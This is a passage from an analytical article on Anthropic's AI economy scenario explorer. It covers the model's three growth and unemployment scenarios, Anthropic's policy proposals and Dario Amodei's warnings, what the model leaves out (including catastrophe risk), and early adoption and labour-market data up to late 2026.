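A boom of that size would raise tax revenue, but by less than one might expect from the growth figures. Total pay is the same as without AI, so taxes on pay would bring in little extra. The new income goes to capital, which the United States taxes more lightly than pay. Anthropic warns in its own policy framework that the current tax system would collect a shrinking share of a growing economy. If owners of capital alone paid for the 9 percent transfer, it would take about half of their additional income after depreciation, on top of the taxes they already pay.

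Clark doesn't expect growth that fast himself. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he predicted growth of 3 to 5 percent, which is close to the substantial scenario, where the windfall and the costs are both much smaller. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ben Moll, who doubts that double-digit growth is near, lists five things that would all have to go right for it. Automation would have to spread faster than ever before, people would have to keep buying what AI makes cheap, demand would have to absorb the extra output, no major AI-related cyber incident could occur, and AI would have to start improving itself.

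Even if the money existed, it might not reach the people who lost their jobs. Korinek and colleagues write that transfers of this size in response to technological change "have no precedent". They cite research by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson on US regions whose industries competed with imports from China, and conclude from such episodes that compensation mostly doesn't happen on its own.

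Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) includes a proposal for an automation program similar to Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US program for workers hurt by trade. It would start at about $700 million a year. The loss in the extreme scenario is more than 5,000 times that amount, and the loss in the substantial scenario is about 800 times. The proposal allows the program to grow with displacement, but more money wouldn't make the benefits easier to get. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said that trade assistance failed after NAFTA because the benefits were too hard to get, Fortune (2026) reports.

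### Anthropic's policy proposals

Anthropic began grouping policies by the severity of disruption almost a year before it released the explorer. Its October 2025 list has nine ideas, mostly from outside economists and policy experts, and Anthropic notes that they aren't necessarily its own positions. Training subsidies and faster permits for data centers and power lines are meant for nearly any future. Help for displaced workers and taxes on AI use are meant for moderate disruption. The list reserves national funds that own stakes in AI for the most severe disruption.

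In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published recommendations of its own, the Economic Policy Framework, with unemployment as the main trigger.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | investment accounts for all working-age adults; wage insurance; training grants; easier entry to licensed occupations; tax credits for firms that retrain and keep workers |
| About 10% | longer unemployment benefits that start automatically; help for the hardest-hit industries; payments for basic needs; rules and incentives that slow displacement |
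| Above historical peaks | long-term income support; new taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use; possibly a basic income or public funds that own AI shares |

Anthropic is least certain about the last group and says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies there. According to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic has also committed $350 million: $200 million for research on which policies work and $150 million for a fellowship program for people early in their careers.

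The modest and substantial scenarios, with unemployment of 3.9 and 4.6 percent, belong in the first group. The extreme scenario's unemployment rate of 11.9 percent is higher than any annual average since the Second World War, so that scenario falls somewhere between the second and third groups.

The explorer's model also shows a weakness of using unemployment as the trigger. If knowledge workers' pay were fully flexible, unemployment in the extreme scenario would be only 3.1 percent, but their pay would be 42 percent below the no-AI path. A government watching only unemployment would miss this loss. Anthropic recognizes the general problem and recommends also tracking wages, labor force participation and the labor share, but doesn't say what levels should trigger a response.

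Several of the proposals correspond to settings in the explorer. Easier licensing, training and better job matching would make changing occupations easier, which a user can represent by raising the search discount. Anthropic cites evidence that short training programs tied to specific employers have raised incomes significantly, while results for traditional government retraining are mixed. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job, would have no effect in the model because it leaves out the pay cuts that many displaced workers take. US evidence suggests that wage insurance can pay for itself, though studies in Canada and Germany are less encouraging.

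The investment accounts are a response to the extreme scenario, in which nearly all of the gain goes to people who own capital. But the accounts need time to grow. At the model's normal return of 6.5 percent, $1,000 invested in mid-2026 would be worth about $1,250 at the start of 2030. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts can't make up for job losses that happen soon.

The most unusual proposal is to slow job displacement. If unemployment reached about 10 percent and the economy could no longer adapt, Anthropic would support rules on how fast firms replace workers. It wants the rules to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. The cost could be large, since lower adoption reduces GDP in the model more than almost any other change.

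Governments might also change the outcome by influencing how firms use AI, without slowing it down. Peter McCrory told Axios that the scenarios are "not predetermined", and the model's results are consistent with that, at least in theory. If the extreme scenario's AI were combined with the modest scenario's automation share and new-task ratio, the average worker would be considerably better off. Policies that led firms to use AI this way would greatly reduce the need to compensate workers. However, no one has shown that governments can do this, and the model treats both the automation share and the new-task ratio as assumptions.

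### Dario Amodei's warnings

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted greater disruption than most of the explorer's scenarios show. In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. He also described a possible future in which the economy grows by 10 percent a year and 20 percent of people have no job.

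The five-year period he gave ends in May 2030, a few months after the explorer's last date. Of the three scenarios, only the extreme one reaches his range, with unemployment of 11.9 percent, which is near the bottom. That rises to 15.2 percent if knowledge workers' pay is very rigid. Unemployment in the substantial scenario is 4.6 percent, less than half of his lowest figure. The explorer can't be used to test his claim about entry-level jobs, because it doesn't distinguish workers by age or seniority.

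Amodei's emphasis has changed several times since. He returned to the dangers of AI in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in that essay, according to Lichtenberg (2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). In May 2026 he was more optimistic and suggested that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people would expand the remaining 10 percent and become far more productive. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there is a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts. He said he warns about job losses so that governments and companies can prepare.

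Lichtenberg contrasts these warnings with a July 2026 essay by McCrory, who found no material rise in unemployment from AI and didn't expect a noticeable one within a year. McCrory and Amodei disagree about how likely a crisis is, but McCrory's one-year forecast doesn't rule out Amodei's. In the explorer, the scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, so even the extreme one is compatible with a calm labor market in mid-2027.

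Amodei also suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3 percent of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models. It could help pay for retraining or unemployment benefits, but it couldn't fund the transfer in the extreme scenario. Even 3 percent of all capital income in that scenario would raise about $0.7 trillion a year, less than a fifth of the $3.9 trillion loss.

### Anthropic's interest in the results

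Anthropic is modeling the effects of its own product and has money at stake in what people conclude. It filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, less than seven weeks after releasing the explorer. A scenario in which AI raises capital income by 81 percent is attractive to investors, even if it alarms office workers. Axios reported the common charge that Amodei's warnings are hype. He replied that skeptics should ask themselves, "what if they're right?"

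The warnings could also hurt the company by encouraging regulation, taxes or public hostility. When Amodei sounded more optimistic in May, Fortune suggested that either he had changed his mind or predicting mass unemployment had become too politically damaging. Commercial interest could therefore explain either a frightening forecast or a reassuring one, so it is a poor guide to whether a forecast is wrong.

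The policy proposals are also mixed in how they would affect Anthropic. It supports studying taxes on AI use that would reduce its own profits, but faster permits for data centers would help it directly. It also wants the public investment accounts to be able to hold shares in AI companies, which they currently can't. Donating the shares would cost the companies money, but if the accounts bought them, the companies would gain a large new group of investors.

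Korinek and colleagues took several steps that make the model easier to trust. They published all 44 equations, so anyone can rerun the scenarios or find mistakes, such as the apparent double subtraction in the compensation figures. Their reviewers included prominent skeptics of an AI boom, such as Daron Acemoglu and Ben Moll. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, two of which show far less unemployment than Anthropic's chief executive has warned of. They also disclose that they used Claude as a research and writing assistant and say their views aren't necessarily Anthropic's.

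Anthropic still influences the results by choosing the default settings. The best example is the capital supply elasticity of 3, since a lower value would make AI look worse for workers. Other choices, such as leaving out AI's ability to speed up AI research, work against the company's interest, so the choices don't consistently favor it.

Outsiders will find it harder to correct for the model's dependence on Anthropic's data, because the starting value for capability comes from records of how people use Claude. In its policy framework, Anthropic concedes that one company's data is incomplete. It proposes that the government should require AI companies to report how customers use their systems, and should set up a unit to track the economic effects. That unit could run the published equations with data from the whole industry and choose its own defaults.

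## What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues name most of the model's omissions themselves, including weak consumer demand, recessions, financial turmoil, robotics, politics and catastrophe. The table gives the likely effect of adding each one and the scenarios where it matters.

| Omission | Likely effect of including it | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weak consumer demand | higher unemployment, lower GDP | mainly extreme |
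| More expensive borrowing | less capital, lower pay | substantial and extreme |
| Recession or financial bust | higher unemployment, lower GDP | all three, perhaps most in modest |
| Robots | higher GDP, lower pay outside knowledge work | substantial and extreme |
| Better use of existing machines | higher GDP and labor share | all three |
| Differences among workers | similar averages, larger losses for some people | all three |
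| Political resistance | slower adoption, less disruption | mainly extreme |
| Catastrophe | the results no longer apply | mainly extreme |

### The outside review

The 18 economists who commented on the draft include Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Emi Nakamura, David Romer and Ben Moll. The technical report cites research by at least 11 of them. Moll and Pascual Restrepo, for example, helped develop the theory behind the capital supply setting, and Ludo Visschers helped develop the method for removing false job changes from the survey data. The cited economists were well placed to notice any misuse of their work. But many of them build similar models, so they may have been less likely to ask whether this kind of model suits the problem.

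Their comments prompted two changes to the model. AI can now raise the return to capital, and the two groups have separate wages. Both changes made the results less favorable to workers in the occupations AI affects. With a fixed return to capital, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 30 percent above the no-AI path instead of 10 percent.

Anthropic didn't ask the reviewers to endorse the model, so they don't necessarily agree with it. Moll, for example, has bet against growth as fast as in the extreme scenario. The unresolved criticisms Anthropic lists include doubts about whether exposed occupations will shrink and how much AI will speed up research. Reviewers also pointed out that the model doesn't follow individual workers and leaves out spending on data centers.

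### Whether anyone would buy the extra output

Suppose a company replaces 100 accountants with AI. The accountants eat out less, so a nearby restaurant lays off a cook, who then spends less too. The day after the release, Nolan criticized the model for leaving out this fall in spending. The model calculates what firms can produce, but not whether anyone can afford to buy it. Its equations don't specify how much of GDP people consume and how much firms invest. Prices in the model adjust until everything sells, but in reality, firms that lose customers often keep their prices and cut jobs instead.

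Suppose that for every ten people who lose work because of AI, spending falls enough that three others lose their jobs, and that these further losses lead to more at the same rate. Unemployment in the extreme scenario would then be about 15 percent instead of 11.9. The omission makes little difference in the substantial scenario, where unemployment would be 4.9 percent instead of 4.6.

Total income in the extreme scenario rises by a third, so demand would fall short only if the people who receive that income don't spend or invest it. The technology publisher O'Reilly warns of this danger, with profits piling up while the rest of the economy is starved of money. Nearly all of the increase in income goes to owners of capital. If they spend 40 cents of each extra dollar and workers spend 90, consumption rises by about 13 percent of no-AI GDP, while output rises by 32 percent. Firms would have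 to sell the remaining output, equal to 19 percent of no-AI GDP, mostly as equipment and buildings.

Replacing the scenario's extra capital as it wears out takes about 10 percentage points of GDP a year, and building it takes far more. While construction lasts, too much demand and rising inflation therefore seem more likely than too little demand. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, and the economist Phil Trammell also discussed why a collapse in demand is unlikely. The risk of a collapse would be much greater if investors lost confidence and stopped building while AI was still displacing workers.

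### Borrowing costs, busts and recessions

The model includes the machines that AI needs but not the financial system that pays for them. This has at least three consequences.

First, the model omits the spending boom that comes before any gain in productivity. Jason Furman estimated that construction and rising share prices had raised GDP by 0.6 percent, about as much as the entire gain from AI that the modest scenario implies for mid-2026. Adding the boom would raise the model's GDP projections in the early years, when the effects it already includes are small.

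It also probably makes borrowing too cheap. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, so firms have to offer them a higher return. In standard growth theory,

change in return ≈ θ × change in the annual growth of consumption per person

where θ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. Economists often use values between 1 and 2. The model has no such link, and the net return in the extreme scenario rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. If consumption grew just 5 points faster and θ were 1, the return would reach 11.5 percent. That is higher than in the run with scarce capital, where a return of 10.3 percent goes with an average wage 9 percent below the no-AI path.

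Even one extra point of consumption growth in the substantial scenario would put the return at about 7.5 percent, enough to push the average wage slightly below the no-AI path. Foreign savers could soften this effect, because their incomes might grow more slowly, so they would lend at lower rates. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that including the missing link between consumption growth and the return could raise the return substantially, and they plan to add it. Until then, the finding that average pay rises in all three scenarios is much less secure than the finding that GDP rises.

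The third consequence is that investors in the model never build too much. Gizmodo criticized the explorer for ignoring the possibility of an AI bubble bursting. The model has only one kind of capital, so a surplus data center could become a truck or an office building. Real data centers can't be converted this way, and their owners may have borrowed to build them.

A bust is most likely if AI disappoints, which makes the modest scenario less safe than it looks. The extra capital in that scenario is worth about $2.7 trillion by 2030. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would spend almost that much between mid-2026 and 2030 if they kept spending at the rate planned for this year. Some of that spending is abroad or unrelated to AI, and servers wear out quickly, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that if investment kept growing and AI had only modest effects, many investors would lose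 money. The resulting recession could eliminate more jobs than AI does in the substantial scenario.

The model also leaves out ordinary recessions, since its no-AI path grows 2 percent every year. A recession would affect the economy with or without AI, so it wouldn't necessarily change the gap between the AI and no-AI paths, but its effect could easily be larger than that gap. US unemployment peaked at just under 10 percent after the global financial crisis, while AI adds only 0.8 points in the substantial scenario. The explorer's unemployment figures are best read as AI's contribution on top of whatever else happens.

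### Robots and physical work

The model limits AI's direct effects to knowledge work, so displaced workers can move to occupations that AI doesn't directly affect. In the extreme scenario, pay in those occupations ends up 34 percent higher than it would be without AI.

The model's equations can show roughly how much this result depends on the absence of robots. The table assumes that robots do some physical work without people, at 36 percent lower cost, and that they create no new tasks. It keeps employment in each occupation group at the scenario's level, so robots affect physical workers only through their pay. These calculations aren't in the technical report.

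| | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Pay outside knowledge work, without robots | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Same, if robots do 10 percent of physical work | about −6% | about +21% |
| Share of physical work at which the gain disappears | about 5% | a little under 25% |

If robots did 10 percent of physical work in the extreme scenario, GDP would be about 40 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32 percent. But if pay outside knowledge work were slow to fall, robots would also cause unemployment there, and displaced knowledge workers would find fewer openings.

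Anthropic says on the explorer's page that it left out "hyper-capable robots", a phrase that makes the omission sound more remote than it is. Driving counts as physical work in the model, so self-driving trucks and taxis would count toward the 5 percent that removes the gain in the substantial scenario. In the extreme scenario, firms also have strong reasons to automate physical work, because the people who do it become scarce and expensive. And if AI can improve itself, it could presumably help design robots.

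Manufacturing robots would still take time, which is the best defense of leaving them out of the model. Korinek and colleagues say robotics is the main reason they stop at 2030. That seems reasonable for GDP and for pay in knowledge work, but the 34 percent raise for everyone else depends on robots arriving late.

### Gains the model doesn't count

Some omissions make AI look less beneficial than it might be. Besides the weak link between AI and research, the model leaves out improvements to work that machines already did before 2024. For example, AI could make a warehouse's existing conveyor system run better without taking over any task from a person. Capital earns 40 percent of national income, so if AI made all of this work 5 percent cheaper, TFP would rise by about 2 percent, almost two thirds of the gain in the substantial scenario. Cheaper machine work would also raise the labor share,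 because people would spend a smaller part of their income on it and more on work that people do.

The model also leaves out the value of what people do with AI at home. If a family uses AI for its tax return instead of paying an accountant, GDP may fall even though the family is better off. Including such benefits would make every scenario look better, but it wouldn't replace the accountant's lost income.

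### Differences among workers

The model assigns the same wage to everyone in a group, so it doesn't show who within the group gains and who loses, even when the average is right. In the substantial scenario, knowledge workers' pay ends up 0.3 percent below the no-AI path. The average would be the same if half of them earned 10 percent more and the other half earned a little over 10 percent less.

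Age is probably one factor in how AI affects workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory and Dario Amodei agree that early-career workers in highly exposed jobs are the most vulnerable now. They disagree about whether this is a sign of worse to come or part of a normal adjustment, and the model can't help settle that question.

The effect of skill is harder to predict because it depends on which tasks AI takes over. Korinek and colleagues cite research by Autor and Thompson showing that pay can rise when automation removes the least expert tasks in an occupation. If AI enters a bookkeeper's receipts, the remaining job is mostly judgment, and fewer people can do it. If AI makes the judgments instead, more people can do what remains, and pay falls. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson find that technology that standardizes tasks can lower wages without lowering employment. The explorer can't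 produce that outcome because knowledge employment always falls in it.

McCrory himself expects AI to widen inequality among workers. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* (赵, 2026) reports that he said at a September discussion at Harvard that the main adopters of AI are highly paid, highly skilled people. He also described an Anthropic finding that stronger AI models consistently got better deals when negotiating with weaker ones, and that people didn't notice. If this happens in real markets, people and firms that can afford the best AI will gain at others' expense. The model leaves out this bargaining advantage because it assumes perfect competition.

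The model also leaves out where people live. It has one national labor market, so a programmer in Seattle can take any construction job in Texas. If knowledge work made up 80 percent of jobs in one city and 45 percent in another, the extreme scenario's 21.5 percent fall in knowledge employment would remove 17 percent of jobs in the first city and 10 percent in the second. People who couldn't move would stay unemployed longer. Korinek and colleagues list differences by region, skill, length of service and demographic group as possible additions.

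Adding these differences to the model, along with the pay cuts many people take when they change occupations, would probably alter the national averages less than adding robots or a financial crisis would. But in every scenario, they matter for working out which people will need help.

### Politics

Axios notes that the scenarios leave out opposition to data centers and demands to pause AI development. A user can partly represent both by adjusting the model's inputs. Blocking data centers makes capital harder to supply, which corresponds to a lower capital supply elasticity. A pause would hold back the capability share and the gain per task. McCrory has compared a tax on AI use to a carbon tax, as a way to discourage excessive adoption, and a user could represent such a tax with a lower adoption share.

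The model doesn't include people's reactions to what happens. In the extreme scenario, firms keep cutting knowledge jobs and adopting AI as planned through 2028 and 2029, a period that includes a presidential election. Voters would probably demand protection well before unemployment reached 12 percent. Political resistance would tend to reduce both the disruption and the growth, and it would be strongest in the scenario where both are largest.

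Governments could also speed up AI, for instance to stay ahead of China, or support the unemployed so that they keep spending. It isn't certain how governments would respond, but in the extreme scenario it is implausible that they wouldn't respond at all by 2030. Leaving out a political response is a reasonable simplification in the other two scenarios, where unemployment stays below 5 percent.

### Catastrophe

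The evening before the release, three Anthropic researchers publicly warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's alignment science work, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent and admitted that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Gizmodo mocked the company for publishing a model of the economy in 2030 that left out this outcome.

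The technical report names catastrophic risks first among the forces it leaves out and says they could be important in any of the scenarios. In June, Stanford GSB (2026) quoted Charles Jones, one of the report's authors, as saying of superintelligence, "Maybe it doesn't end well." He also worries about AI that could hack the electric grid or the financial system. Such an attack could lower GDP and set back AI adoption without killing anyone, so the excluded risks include more than extinction.

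A model that assumes no catastrophe can still be useful. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over a decade implies about a 3.5 percent chance by the start of 2030, so the explorer's assumption has a more than 96 percent chance of holding until then. A government designing unemployment insurance can reasonably plan on that assumption, because nobody would need the insurance after a catastrophe.

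The risk probably differs between scenarios, though. People who fear losing control of AI see the most danger in self-improving AI, which the extreme scenario would probably require. If, for illustration, the extreme scenario had a 20 percent chance and carried all of the 3.5 percent risk, about one in six extreme-scenario futures would end in extinction before 2030.

This makes the explorer a poor guide to how fast AI should advance. Someone who compares the extreme scenario with the substantial one sees GDP 24 points higher and unemployment 7 points higher, but not the greater danger that may come with them. Anthropic also says that the main challenge in the extreme scenario is to share the gains broadly. Gizmodo's criticism applies here too, because if Hubinger's estimate is anywhere near right, the main challenge is to survive.

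## What the data show so far

Korinek and colleagues write that researchers could potentially measure every input to the explorer, and that it may become clear "within a year or two" which kind of future is unfolding. Korinek told Axios that the things to watch are how fast AI's capabilities grow, how fast it spreads and how much it raises productivity where people use it. The three months of data published since the release cover adoption fairly well and most of the other inputs poorly.

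### How far apart the paths are

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI performing 1.4 percent of the economy's task instances. Values for later dates come from the model's S-curves.

| Task instances done with AI | Jan 2027 | Jan 2028 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Substantial | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 12.0% |
| Extreme | 2.6% | 7.5% | 17.0% | 30.0% |

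The lowest and highest paths are only one percentage point apart in January 2027, and the 1.4 percent figure for mid-2026 could be too low by a factor of two or three. A measurement of 2.6 percent in January could therefore mean that the economy is on the extreme path, or that it is on the modest path and the true figure for mid-2026 was 2.2 percent.

The share's growth since mid-2026 is more informative than its level, because much of the error in the starting point cancels out. By January 2027, the share has grown by 17 percent on the modest path, 42 percent on the substantial one and 83 percent on the extreme one. A survey could detect differences that large if its question stayed the same. By January 2028, the share is 1.6, 2.8 and 5.3 times its starting value on the three paths, so even a crude measure should distinguish the extreme path from the modest one.

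### Adoption is rising faster than in the modest scenario

The Census Bureau's survey of firms comes closest to a regular measure of AI adoption. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the survey's results since November 2025, when 17.3 percent of firms with employees used AI in some business function. By early October 2026, 24.6 percent did.

Each firm answers every twelve weeks, so surveys twelve weeks apart mostly cover the same firms. Adoption averaged 21.3 percent across three surveys centered on late June and 24.1 percent across the three surveys twelve weeks later, a rise of 13 percent. In the two preceding twelve-week periods it rose 7 and then 9 percent, so adoption has been speeding up.

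Over the same twelve summer weeks, the model's adoption share rises by 5 percent in the modest scenario, 11 percent in the substantial one and 16 percent in the extreme one. If the share of task instances done with AI grew as fast as the share of firms using it, adoption would be slightly ahead of the substantial scenario.

New adopters probably use AI for little of their work at first, in which case the share of instances grows more slowly than the share of firms. But firms that already use AI may be using it for more of their work, which the survey question doesn't measure. New adopters also can't account for all the growth in the larger scenarios, because raising the adoption share from 0.10 to 0.60 without deeper use would require the share of firms using AI to grow sixfold, from about 21 percent to well over 100 percent.

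AI use has also grown quickly at large firms, which employ more than half of US workers. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that about 30 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in February and about 40 percent in October.

The Census Bureau has since changed its question. An executive order in September renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", and the survey adopted the new term on 19 October, with a note that it was formerly called AI. The first two results after the change were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so there was no obvious jump. But IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of firms are now unsure whether they use it, a higher share than before, though no one has shown that the new name is the reason.

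An earlier change to the question shows how much wording can matter. According to the think tank EIG, the share of firms using AI was 10 percent in September 2025, when the question covered only the production of goods and services, and 17.3 percent two months later, when the question was broader. Comparisons of 2027 with mid-2026 will have to allow for the latest change in wording.

Payment records don't depend on what firms call the technology. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showing that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, puts the figure at 55.9 percent. He notes that it covers only businesses in Ramp's transaction data and counts any payment during the month. It therefore can't be taken as the adoption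 rate for all US firms.

Time spent using AI would be closer to the model's measure, which is the share of task instances that AI performs. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report in *Firm Data on AI* that senior executives in four countries used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or just under 4 percent of a 40-hour week. In the model, AI's share of knowledge workers' task instances is about 2 percent in mid-2026. Executives aren't typical knowledge workers, but the comparison adds to the suspicion that the model's starting value is too low.

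### Capability has jumped, but not in the model's units

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how well AI agents do real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

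The index is stricter and narrower than the model's capability share, so a score of 41.3 percent doesn't mean that the share is 0.41. It is stricter because AI has to finish a whole project alone, whereas a task counts toward the capability share if AI can help with it. It is narrower because freelance projects come with a written brief and end in a file that the client can inspect, which isn't true of most of what a nurse or a sales manager does.

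A sixteenfold rise in completed projects within thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the modest scenario, where the capability share rises only from 0.14 to 0.20 by 2030. The rise doesn't help much in choosing between the other two scenarios, because nobody knows how to convert the index into a share of all paid work.

The most direct check would be to recalculate the 0.14 from current records of Claude use, which would show how many more tasks people now use Claude for. The result would reflect use as well as capability, but it would measure the same thing as the original figure.

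### Some inputs differ from the start

Capability and adoption start at the same values in every scenario, so measuring them can distinguish the scenarios only over time. The automation share, the gain per task and the search discount already differ between scenarios in 2026, so a good measurement of any of them could support one scenario over the others now.

The model holds the automation share at 0.50, 0.75 or 0.90 throughout, depending on the scenario. Anthropic's Economic Index is the main source for this share, but as of mid-November its last update was on 26 June, before Anthropic released the explorer. In 2025 the share was a little under half for chat, which is close to the modest scenario, and about three quarters for business traffic, which is close to the substantial one. A newer figure of the same kind would do little to show which scenario is right, because records of conversations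 don't show whether an employer still pays someone to do the task.

The starting values for the gain per task imply cost savings of 26, 30 and 36 percent. Field trials would have to be very precise to distinguish those values, and cover the whole range of work people do with AI. The newest evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Wilmers and colleagues found in October that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. They also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as employees adopted new AI tools.

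Following the same people rules out the possibility that better workers simply use more AI, but not other changes at a company that was growing quickly. Output per employee also leaves out the cost of running the AI agents, so it can rise faster than the saving per task.

Yotzov and colleagues found much smaller effects in ordinary firms, where nine in ten executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment over the past three years. This result fits all three scenarios, not only the modest one, because in the model AI has raised productivity by only 0.3 or 0.4 percent by mid-2026, and few executives would notice a gain that small.

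The executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years. A rough calculation with the model's equations puts the gain in output per worker over that period at about 0.7 percent in the modest scenario and a little over 4 percent in the substantial one. The executives' forecast therefore falls between the two scenarios, closer to the modest one.

### A test of how easily people change occupations

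The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys displaced workers every two years, so its next results will cover people who lost jobs up to the end of 2027. The government's monthly household survey allows a quicker test. In the 2010s, 19 percent of unemployed knowledge workers who found a job found it outside knowledge work. If hiring in the two groups stayed in its normal proportions, the substantial scenario's search discount would lower that figure to 10 percent, and the extreme scenario's to 5 percent.

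The model applies each scenario's discount from 2024 onward. Taken literally, the larger scenarios therefore imply that far fewer people now move between groups than did in the 2010s. Researchers could check this with a year or two of public data.

If the figure were close to 19 percent, the discounts in the two larger scenarios would be wrong for today's job seekers. They could still be right later if changing groups becomes harder when many people try it at once.

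### Jobs and pay

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The unemployment rate is 0.2 points above the model's normal level. That difference is too small to attribute to AI. It also wouldn't show which of the model's scenarios is occurring, because even in the substantial scenario unemployment rises by only 0.8 points by 2030.

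Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with more than 160 million workers. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it when it is the real reason. Goldman also estimates that data centers have raised construction employment by 319,000 above its trend. In the model, people also move from office work to physical work, but they do so because the economy gets richer rather than because of a building boom that may end.

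Firms report that AI has had little net effect on their employment. The Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 percent said AI had increased it, 2.0 percent said AI had reduced it and 95.7 percent reported no change. The answers were nearly the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. These answers don't cover jobs that a firm lost because its competitors or customers used AI.

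Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence about pay in exposed occupations as mixed, citing two 2025 studies of starting wages. In their view, the calm labor market could mean either that AI's effects will stay small or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change.

Judging by the model, layoffs would be a late sign of the larger change. In the extreme scenario, firms need about 3 percent fewer knowledge workers over the course of 2027. That is 0.25 percent a month, well below the normal quit rate of 0.63 percent. Cuts exceed resignations only later. By 2029 the scenario implies at least 300,000 layoffs a month, so one month would exceed Goldman's count for three and a half years.

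Hiring would fall much sooner. If people kept quitting at the normal rate, firms in 2027 would hire about 40 percent fewer knowledge workers than normal in the extreme scenario, about 9 percent fewer in the substantial one, and 2 percent fewer in the modest one. But people quit less when jobs are scarce, so hiring would probably fall further.

In Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies, people described few layoffs and reduced hiring, as the model would predict at this stage. But without a measure of how much hiring has fallen, these reports fit any of the scenarios. The companies all use Claude, so they are probably ahead of the rest of the economy in adopting AI. In the interviews, the most valuable uses of AI often required companies to reorganize roles and workplaces, which is one reason to expect slower change elsewhere.

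### Why 53 percent and 60 percent can both be right

Brown reported in Axios that workers' share of the economy fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The model starts from a share of 60 percent, which falls to 56.1 percent by 2030 in the substantial scenario. Workers might therefore appear to have already lost more than that scenario predicts.

The two figures measure different things. Korinek and colleagues use 60 percent as a conventional value for the whole US economy. Brown doesn't name her measure, but 53 percent is close to recent values of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' labor share for nonfarm businesses. That series leaves out government, where most of the measured output is pay. Suppose businesses produce $85 of every $100 and pay workers 53 percent of it, or $45. If government and nonprofits pay workers nearly all of the other $15, workers receive about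 60 percent of the total.

Statisticians also disagree about how to divide the income of the self-employed. If a plumber owns her business, her income is partly a wage and partly a return on her van and tools, and each measure splits it differently.

Changes in one measure over time are more useful than comparisons between two measures. From mid-2026 to January 2028, the model's labor share falls by about 0.1 percentage points in the modest scenario, 0.8 points in the substantial one and 3 points in the extreme one. Even a fall of 0.8 points would be ambiguous, because the labor share was declining long before people used AI at work. The model's no-AI path holds the share at 60 percent, so a continuation of the old trend could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

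### The earliest signs

The table lists signs that could distinguish the scenarios by early 2028. The automation shares are assumptions of the scenarios, and the other figures are rough calculations from the model's equations. The figures for hiring, growth and the labor share leave out the unemployment that AI causes.

| Sign | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-performed instances with no worker involved, already in 2026 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
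| Unemployed knowledge workers' new jobs that are outside knowledge work, already in 2026 | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| Growth in AI's share of task instances, mid-2026 to January 2027 | 17% | 42% | 83% |
| Hiring of knowledge workers in 2027, compared with normal | −2% | −9% | −40% |
| GDP growth during 2027 | 2.2% | 3.3% | about 7% |
| Fall in the labor share, mid-2026 to January 2028, points | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3 |

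Hiring is probably the most useful of these indicators. The government measures it every month, and in the extreme scenario it changes a lot before unemployment has risen much. GDP growth of 7 percent, or even 6 percent after allowing for unemployment, would also be unmistakable. But growth of 3.3 percent in one year wouldn't prove much, since the US economy has often grown that fast without AI.

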